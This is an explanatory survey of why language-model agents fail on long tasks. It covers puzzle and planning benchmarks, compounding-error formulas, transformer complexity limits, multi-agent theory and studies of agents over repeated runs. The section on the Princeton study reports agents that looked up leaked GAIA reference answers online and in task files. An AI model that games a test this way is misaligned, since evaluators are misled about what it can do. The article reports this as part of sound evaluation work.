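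The headline result is for a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. o4-mini simulated its first plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but executed a flawed plan and returned an invalid answer. A four-seat boat makes the puzzle easy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved larger versions in text, so o4-mini's success is weaker evidence than the five-pair result, although that result comes from a handful of conversations. GPT-4o's failure matters to developers because a tool helps only if the model gives it a sound plan or uses it to check the plan.

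Lawsen similarly asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to 15-disk Hanoi, and they nearly always got it right. Lawsen ran few trials, though, and such programs are in many textbooks, so the models may have recalled one. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* avoids the recall problem by using generated circuits of increasing depth. In that 2026 paper, two leading models still collapsed on deep circuits without tools, but stayed much more stable when they could write and run code.

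A tool that only checks moves, leaving the model to come up with them, seems to help less. *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, a 2026 test built on logic puzzles, let models make a move, check the board for broken rules and correct themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 27% when answering directly and 56% with checking, but the second figure comes from a much smaller set of puzzles. On the same 84 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%.

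Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can derive it. The comparison is fair if the aim is to study reasoning, but a company deploying an agent wants the answer and has little reason to make a model write out what a ten-line program can do.

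### How much of the collapse is left

Despite the criticism, the Hanoi result still holds for models from early 2025, which made mistakes within the first few hundred moves even when the prompt gave the solution procedure and they had plenty of room left for output. The River Crossing result holds only for cases with few solutions. The evidence is much weaker for the broader suggestion that reasoning models may face a fundamental barrier, because a different model solved some of the same puzzles and using code removed much of the difficulty.

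Newer models still lose accuracy abruptly when some puzzles get harder. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once complexity passed a threshold that differed between puzzles. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were using a genuine algorithm, so an abrupt drop suggests shallow heuristics.

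A solver can seem to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi even if its skill at each move hasn't changed, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that got 99.9% of moves right, with errors at random, would finish eight disks 77% of the time but eleven disks only 13%. *A model of errors in transformers*, a 2026 paper, gave models an explicit rule for every Hanoi move and found that their falling accuracy fitted a gradual build-up of small random errors.

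Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of random error by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random sampling. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but a model can still make small mistakes without it.

### Planning tests

Planning problems usually require the solver to find the steps as well as write them down. For several years the standard test was PlanBench, a collection from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In its best-known problems, the solver must find a sequence of moves that rearranges a few blocks. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic but gives the actions unrelated names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". Early models did poorly on the ordinary version and almost always failed the renamed one. Many researchers took this as evidence that the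 models were relying on familiar words. As late as February 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* reported that the best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced a valid plan for about 17% of 160 problems.

Results have since changed a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The study was later extended to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 360 newly generated problems cover eight domains, such as transport and elevator control. PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools. A renamed version of the problems replaced every meaningful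 name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Renaming reduced the number of problems GPT-5 solved by about a quarter, but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total by only 6%. Recognizing the original domains probably explains little of Gemini's success. In its reasoning, it often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names, for example by noticing that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban, and it could then have used what it had learned about them in training. But it solved only seven fewer problems across the four domains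 it never recognized, the same drop as across the four it did. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a 2026 study of Gemini 3 Pro, suggests another explanation. On block-stacking problems, the model used its written reasoning as working memory and worked through the towers step by step, much as a search program would.

These results make it hard to argue that language models cannot plan. Some of the plans were very long, including a correct one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 wrote in the elevator domain, where each step is simple. But the averages hide large differences between domains. On Childsnack, a sandwich-making problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 31. On Rovers, which involves routing vehicles and collecting samples, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34.

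A classical planner that cannot solve a problem runs out of time without returning a plan, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks complete but breaks a rule. Corrêa and colleagues used a separate program to find and discard such plans. The planners also ran on a single processor core, typically finished within seconds, and used a tiny fraction of the energy that the models did. The comparison accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one. For a task with fixed, written rules, it makes sense to have the model describe the problem and a planner search for the solution.

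### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Hanoi debate confused planning with execution. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. An agent booking a flight may sensibly plan to check the times, baggage allowance and discounts for every flight, and still make a mistake on the twentieth.

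One experiment tested execution alone by giving each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

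Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's earlier errors made new ones more likely, and tested this by editing the conversation so that a chosen share of the previous answers was wrong. When all the previous answers were correct, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy at that turn fell. The score counted only whether a model updated its previous total correctly, so the drop came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

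Larger models were no less affected, and asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the old history helped. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors did no harm. The result covers only one family of models and one simple task, so other reasoning models may still be affected.

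Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, and with accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures don't carry over to puzzles like Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the one before.

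### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later work confirms that models can fail even when they only have to execute a given procedure, and gives a better idea of where they fail. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models a complete arithmetic procedure and two starting numbers. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. In many failed answers, the models skipped steps or never gave a result. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of just the previous one. Besides length, the size of the numbers made some procedures difficult. Those that consist entirely of multiplications can produce numbers with more than ninety digits, which makes the later steps much harder than the early ones.

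*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a task closer to an agent's work. GPT-OSS-120B had to compute the MD5 hash of a text, a digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint on the main service, 21 were correct. Pai and Xian emphasize this 62% success rate, but another 71 runs ended without an answer. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 20%, which is probably too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

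The result depended heavily on whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, the success rate fell sharply, even when the same text appeared elsewhere in the conversation. Some hosting services reject this reasoning when a developer sends it back, so the same model can succeed through one provider and fail through another. The finding that deleting history helps came from a task where the history was full of wrong answers, while the MD5 run needs its intermediate results.

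*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning turned off. The model received 400 records one by one, and for each it had to write a running count, do a small addition and flag the record if it had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. But when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were hardly affected. Serval also changed the count in the model's previous answer by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before each record, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

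Not every reminder helped. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model made a mistake in flagging duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. Developers might well repeat the rules as a precaution, so it is worth testing whether this helps. A short statement of the current state worked much better here, but it has to come from a reliable source, such as a program that keeps the count itself.

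Errors also carry forward in more realistic work. In *LongDS-Bench*, a 2026 test of lengthy data analysis, problems specific to long tasks caused 52% to 69% of failures, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Kimi K2.6 at the high end. The most common of these problems was a step that was correct in itself but built on an earlier wrong result.

Newer models still do worse as problems get longer. *ExeWorldBench*, an October 2026 test, has models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event must trigger the next. On one task, scores at 13 stages fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 working in Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked in OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The scenes also require spatial judgment, so length may not be the only cause of the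 decline.

People also do worse as problems get harder. *AgentEscapeBench*, a 2026 test with unfamiliar tools, is one of the few that include human participants. Between its easiest and hardest levels, human success fell from 98.3% to 80.0%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, declined more steeply, from 90.0% to 60.0%, but did not collapse. At a middle level the two were almost equal, with humans at 85.0% and the model at 83.3%.

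### Finding the cause of a failure

A model may get a long problem wrong because it lacks a method, makes a mistake in carrying one out, or runs out of tokens before it finishes. The score is the same in each case, but the remedies are very different.

A developer can test whether a model lacks a method by supplying one and seeing whether the score rises. Searching for a solution is often the hard part. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, found that models from 2024 and 2025 were good at standard calculations but much weaker at the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 6 can be combined as (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. Rahman and Mishra say that the models consistently failed at this game. That seems too strong, because OpenAI's o1 averaged 90% over four equal sets of problems, one of which was the Game of 24, so it must have solved at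 least 60% of the games. When a model does lack the method, clearer instructions, a stronger model or a dedicated search program can help.

If a model still scores low when the prompt gives the method and there is space to spare, the problem is execution, as in eight-disk Hanoi. More instructions are then unlikely to help. It is better to let a program carry out the steps, or at least to store intermediate results outside the model and give it the current values at each step.

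Running out of tokens is easy to recognize because the answer is correct until it breaks off at the token limit. Asking for more reasoning can make this worse, since the reasoning often counts toward the same limit. The developer can raise the limit, split the task or ask for a shorter form of answer, such as a program. An answer that stops well before the limit has a different fault, which a higher limit would not fix. Nearly half of Pai and Xian's unfinished runs stopped this way, within the first 24 of 196 calls.

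Suppose a seller's agent has to quote a price for an order with 300 lines and a bulk discount. If the agent doesn't know the discount rule, the developer can add the rule to its instructions. If it knows the rule but skips line 212, the developer should have ordinary code calculate the total. If the quote breaks off at line 250, the developer can split the order into parts. The skipped line is the most dangerous error, because the quote would still be valid under the protocol and the buyer could accept it.

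## Theories of why errors occur and accumulate

The simplest explanation for failures on long tasks is that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over many steps. If a task has n steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^n. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 49% of its 70-step tasks.

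The same formula shows why small improvements in accuracy per step matter on long tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 690 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. A test of 100 separate steps would barely distinguish a model with 99.9% accuracy from one with 99.99%.

Strictly, p is the chance that a step succeeds when all the earlier ones were right. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can cause new ones. This makes recovery less likely, but it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, because the first mistake has already ruled that out. The formula overestimates the chance of success if steps get harder, for instance because the numbers grow or the context fills up. It underestimates that chance if the agent can notice and repair a mistake, or if errors cluster in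 a few tasks.

### Checking each step and trying again

Now suppose a checker catches a share d of wrong results and never rejects a correct one. If the chance of an error on one try is e, each try ends in one of three ways: a correct result passes (probability 1 − e), a wrong one passes (e(1 − d)), or the checker rejects a wrong one (ed) and the model starts the step afresh. The remaining error is the share of wrong results among those that pass, e(1 − d)/(1 − ed).

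With e = 0.01 and d = 0.9, the error per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and success over 70 steps rises from 49% to 93%. The table compares this with some less ideal arrangements. All of them assume a 1% error rate per try and no limit on retries.

| Arrangement | Success over 70 steps | Average number of steps run |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 49% | 70 |
| Check after each step, catching 90% of errors | 93% | 71 |
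| The same, but also rejecting 10% of correct results | 92% | 78 |
| One check at the end, catching 90% of failed runs, then a full restart | 91% | 128 |
| Check after each step, but half of the errors recur on every retry | 68% | 73 |

False alarms do little harm to accuracy as long as the model can keep trying, but mostly just slow it down. A single check at the end also works fairly well in theory, but the agent must be able to start over, which it usually can't do after sending 70 messages.

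Errors that recur are far more damaging. The formula assumes that each retry is independent of the last, but a model that has misread a discount rule will probably misread it again. The agent then repeats the mistake until the checker misses it. The assumption that half of an agent's errors recur is a guess, although errors of this kind caused roughly half of the shortfall on Humanity's First Exam. Limiting retries helps. If the agent may retry once and must then hand the step to a person, 81% of the recurring errors reach that person, provided that the checker's misses are independent.

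The share d also depends on the kind of error. A second copy of the same model may accept the misreading that caused the error. A protocol adapter catches only illegal messages, so if half of an agent's errors are legal but wrong messages, d is 0.5 and success over 70 steps rises only to 70%.

### What training favors

The compounding formula takes the error rate as given. One explanation for the errors themselves is how models are trained. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common in its training text, when the question has a likely wording and when the correct answer is likely text. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where likelihood shouldn't matter.

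One test used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding procedure is the same. A model that relies partly on guessing the next word makes more errors on unlikely sentences because its guesses are more often wrong.

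Later results partly fit this account. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it handled rare variants of common tasks much better than earlier models had, but it still performed better when the text was likely. Random names in planning problems lowered GPT-5's performance considerably, which also fits, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's only slightly. The theory should arguably predict a weakening effect, since developers now also train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, and those rewards don't depend on how likely the answer looks.

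The Alice problem is harder to explain by likelihood. The wordings of its four versions must be about equally likely, yet GPT-4's success on them differed enormously. Likelihood also doesn't obviously explain why a model skips a step in a long procedure.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) offers a related explanation. It tests transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph in which every intermediate result points to the results that depend on it. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, it became almost perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed almost completely on larger ones.

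They also found that correct answers were more likely when pieces of the problem's graph had appeared in the training data. They concluded that the models match fragments of solved problems instead of learning a general procedure. This would explain why a model can do well on problems of a familiar size and fail badly on slightly larger ones. It would also fit the Apple team's suspicion that River Crossing was hard because large versions are rare in training text.

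The theory now looks too strong as a general account of current models. GPT-5 wrote a very long correct plan for a newly generated problem, and GPT-OSS completed some of its MD5 runs without an error. The intermediate numbers in those runs depend on the text being hashed, so the model can't have memorized them. These results are consistent with a weaker version, in which a model learns individual steps from many examples and combines them. People do much the same when they multiply using memorized times tables, so this version doesn't by itself predict failure on new problems.

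### Sorting failures by cause

The 2026 survey by Song and colleagues divides reasoning failures into three groups. Fundamental failures come from the architecture or the training method and affect many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations appear in a particular domain where people would expect competence, such as judging what someone else believes. Robustness failures occur when a model's performance seems adequate but is unstable under slight changes to the problem.

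One failure the survey classes as fundamental is interference, in which earlier information can disrupt a model's recall of a later update. The survey describes this effect as much stronger in models than in people. A buyer's agent that has seen three successive quotes might therefore act on an old one. Song and colleagues relay two suggested causes for weaknesses of this kind. One is that the attention mechanism, by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input, spreads its focus too thinly on complex tasks. The other is that training rewards completing patterns over deliberate reasoning.

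In one theory, the models' biases have three sources. Human writing contains biased judgments, and the models learn them. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, which makes the order of information matter. Training on human ratings can then amplify the raters' biases.

The groups overlap because the survey defines two of them by cause or domain and the third by how the failure looks. It often describes poor robustness as a symptom of a fundamental failure. The label "fundamental" also needs caution, because failure on renamed planning problems once looked like a fixed property of language models, and the best models have since largely overcome it. A developer can see that an agent is unstable, but usually can't tell from the outside whether the architecture is the cause.

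### What one pass can compute

Some limits of the transformer architecture can be proved. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel, so the number of layers sets the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on each other, and this length doesn't grow with the problem.

An example is the task of saying where five cups end up after a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. Following the cups through each shuffle in turn takes as many rounds as there are shuffles. It is faster to merge neighboring shuffles into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which handles 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds and about a million in twenty. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of shuffles, but a model's number of layers is fixed.

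Complexity theorists state this in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. In *Applicative theories can count* (2026), Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis describe the class TC0 as covering circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. In NC1, the gates are ordinary logical ones with a bounded number of inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The shuffling problem is among the hardest in NC1.

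In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, provided its internal numbers have limited precision. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no such transformer of fixed depth can solve the shuffling problem in one pass for lists of every length.

The words "of every length" matter because a 100-layer model using the pairing method would in principle have enough depth to track more shuffles than any context could hold, even if each round took several layers. Training might never find that method. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a particular model loses track after 15 shuffles.

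Writing out intermediate steps removes the fixed limit on depth. Each new token comes from a new pass that can read all the earlier tokens, so a model can write down the positions of the cups after each shuffle and needs only a simple update for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a 2024 paper that the added power depends on the number of steps. A number that grows only logarithmically with the input length adds little, while one proportional to the input length is enough for problems like the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

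This agrees well with the finding that reasoning greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. But the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. A trained model may have different weights, and each written step is another chance to make a mistake.

### Are the conjectures still open?

The limit on one pass depends on the unproved claim that TC0 is smaller than NC1. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes proving strong lower bounds for general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. Such a bound would show that some specific problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Nobody had proved one even for threshold circuits of depth three.

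Neighboring areas have changed a great deal since then. As of October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. They include a proof that random choices don't let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve any additional problems. Judging by the titles, none of the results separates TC0 from NC1.

In November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in a blog post, *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. The proof therefore provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, and whether TC0 equals NC1 still appears to be an open question.

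OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm can determine in much less than exponential time whether a logical formula is satisfiable. The theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. The one-pass limit doesn't depend on the refuted hypothesis, but the refutation is a reason not to treat what most theorists believe as proven.

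A few limits have been proved mathematically. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou showed in 2024 that a single transformer layer can't reliably combine two facts, for example to find someone's grandparent, when the family tree is large enough. Since real models have dozens of layers, this result is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting their failures.

Written reasoning has its own conjectured limit. If P ≠ NP, no model that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve every case of an NP-complete problem, such as deciding whether a network contains a group of mutual friends of a given size. The conjecture that P ≠ NP was also open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* for Computational Complexity. He points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually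 care about".

### A network of agents and one decision maker

Developers often respond to an unreliable agent by adding more agents, so that one plans, another acts and a third reviews. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a limit on what this can achieve. In the paper's model, a hidden state of the task determines the right action. The agents see shared evidence, such as the user's request and some documents, and may also receive private evidence, such as the result of a database query. They pass messages forward, and the last agent chooses an action.

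The theorem compares this network with a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence. Unless new information enters from outside, the network can't achieve a lower expected loss than the decision maker, because the decision maker could simulate the whole network, including its messages, and take the same action. If a better action is available on the same evidence, the decision maker can choose that one instead.

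The same reasoning applies to each message. Let V(H) be the lowest expected loss achievable with information H. If an agent composes a message M from H alone, then V(M) is at least V(H), so a summary can at best preserve the value of the evidence. Suppose the evidence gives half of all orders a 10% chance of arriving late and the other half a 50% chance, but the first agent reports only that each order "may be late". The next agent's best estimate is then 30% for every order. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the expected loss rises from 0.17 to 0.21.

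The theorem has several assumptions:

- Messages flow forward through a finite number of stages. A fixed number of rounds of discussion still fits, with each round counted as a new stage.
- The agents' random choices contain no information about the right answer beyond what is in the evidence.
- The single decision maker sees everything, including each agent's private evidence.
- That decision maker also knows all the relevant probabilities and calculates without error or limit.
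- One loss function measures the quality of the final decision for the whole network.

The fourth assumption, that the decision maker is ideal, matters most in practice because no single call to a language model meets it. Having three copies of a model vote, or having one model write out its reasoning, can therefore improve results without adding outside evidence or contradicting the theorem. Ao and colleagues accept that more computation on the same evidence can help. Their result concerns information, whereas much of the brittleness in earlier experiments came from models misusing information they already had.

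The last assumption excludes bargaining. A buyer and a seller have different goals, and neither wants the other to see everything, so they can't be merged into one decision maker. The theorem applies better within one company's system, where a reviewer adds information by looking up the stock level but not by rereading the same order.

Leaving information out of a report can also create a lot of work for agents later. Ao and colleagues analyze a case that can be pictured as a warehouse with ten particular items and a backup item in one of 1,024 places. A report of ten yes-or-no facts has room either for which of the ten items are available or for where the backup is. If one request in 22 needs the backup, a report on availability lets the next agent answer about 95% of requests immediately, but finding the backup can then take up to 1,023 checks. With a report on the backup's location, about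 half of the immediate answers would be wrong, but no request needs more than one check. The availability report would score higher in an evaluation that counts only immediate answers.

They also derive a rule that a case should go to a human reviewer when the expected loss from acting automatically exceeds that of review. If a wrong shipment costs $200 and a review costs $5, the threshold is a 2.5% chance of error. To apply the rule, a developer needs a reliable estimate of that chance for each case, and a model's stated confidence may not be reliable.

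### From limits to error rates

Theory can show that certain failures are unavoidable under stated assumptions, but it can't give a particular model's error rate. The circuit results concern what some transformer could do on inputs of unlimited length. A real model can fail at a task well within those limits, such as copying a number from one tool call to the next, and it can solve many cases of a problem that is intractable in general. The retry formula gives exact answers only after someone has measured e and d.

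Measuring small per-step error rates takes many runs. If an agent performs a step 300 times without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 70 independent steps, its success rate could then be anywhere from 49% to nearly 100%.

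## Agents tested over repeated runs

An agent makes many decisions during a task, and each one affects what it sees next. One different tool call can make two runs of the same task diverge. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate on-screen controls, shows how an average can hide differences between runs. An agent using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. But 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

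A few runs reveal little about how reliably an agent performs any single task. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs could still have a true success rate of only 55% on that task, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 successes in 30 runs, the lower limit rises to about 90%. *RevengeBench* (2026), a reverse-engineering test, cites research recommending about 30 runs but used five. Because running agents is expensive, researchers often test many tasks and run each one only three to five times. That is enough to measure the average success rate across tasks, but not to show a developer which tasks are safe to give the agent.

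Some researchers report the gap between the best of several runs and their average. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found a gap in all 76 of its main combinations of model, harness and test, which is unsurprising because the best of four runs can never be worse than their average. The size of the gap is more useful, and it was 19.4 percentage points for one MiniMax model on a set of programming tasks, where a developer with good tests could pick out the successful run.

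### τ-bench and its scores

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench in 2024 to measure how much an agent's results vary between runs in customer service. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the state that correct service would produce. The simulated customer may phrase its requests differently each time, so some of the variation between runs comes from the customer. Real customers vary too, so pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all *k* tries, is a fair measure of what a company needs.

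In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on one try. Its chance of passing a retail task eight times in a row was below 25%. By comparison, an agent with a 61% chance on every task would pass eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. Since no model at the time did much better than GPT-4o, the test became a standard way to show that agents were not ready to work alone.

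Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton cite an audit that found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and they test agents only on the other 26. On those tasks GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had a success rate of 79.5%, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The rise from 35% to 79.5% overstates the progress, because agents score considerably higher when the faulty tasks are removed.

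Other tests have since adopted the all-tries measure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks in simulated business software, ran every task three times. In the first round, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks, a lead that could easily disappear in a rerun.

### The Princeton reliability study

The most detailed study of agents over repeated runs is the one by Rabanser and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, the agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers scored each agent on twelve measures in four groups:

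| Group | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
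| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data fields or formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
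| | Harm | Broken rules have mild consequences |

All scores range from 0 to 1. To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that random sampling would not cause the differences between runs. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults.

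Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the everyday idea of a reliable agent. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, the task's score is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks, so two agents with 80% accuracy can score very differently. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1.

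### Two corrections

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains an error in the preprint's version of this formula. The formula divided the spread of the results by the largest spread possible at that success rate, but the method for estimating the spread made it too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, any task with mixed results had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded twice. Four readers noticed the error, and the final version corrects it.

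The old scores are still informative because they amount to the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a table of 13 agents that appears to predate the correction, lists scores from 0.31 to 0.77, or 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks. Even the most consistent agent therefore had mixed results on six tasks.

The second correction concerns leaked answers on GAIA. Each question's file contained the reference answer, and the agent could access its folder. File paths also revealed the name of the test, and copies of the answers were available online. The researchers found many cases of agents going straight to one of these online copies. They removed the answers and the name, blocked the common copies, and repaired some faulty tools. An agent that looks up the answers will seem accurate and consistent, so the corrected GAIA results are the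 ones to use.

### Faults, rephrased instructions and model size

The agents coped well with technical faults and changed data formats. When tools failed at random, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. When the researchers changed the names and arrangement of data fields or the format of dates and times, 14 kept at least 89%.

The fault test was mild, though. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the software triggers a fault on 20% of calls, then retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error should reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. Even an agent that handled every error badly might therefore lose little accuracy.

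Rephrased instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways to imitate casual users, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and small typing errors. Averaged over the two tests, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on the airline tasks but about 9% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, but on GAIA it can lead the agent to start with the wrong web search.

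The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. The order can matter even when the final result is right. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave the customer paying for something the shop doesn't have. The most common rule violations on the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds, although newer models broke far fewer rules overall.

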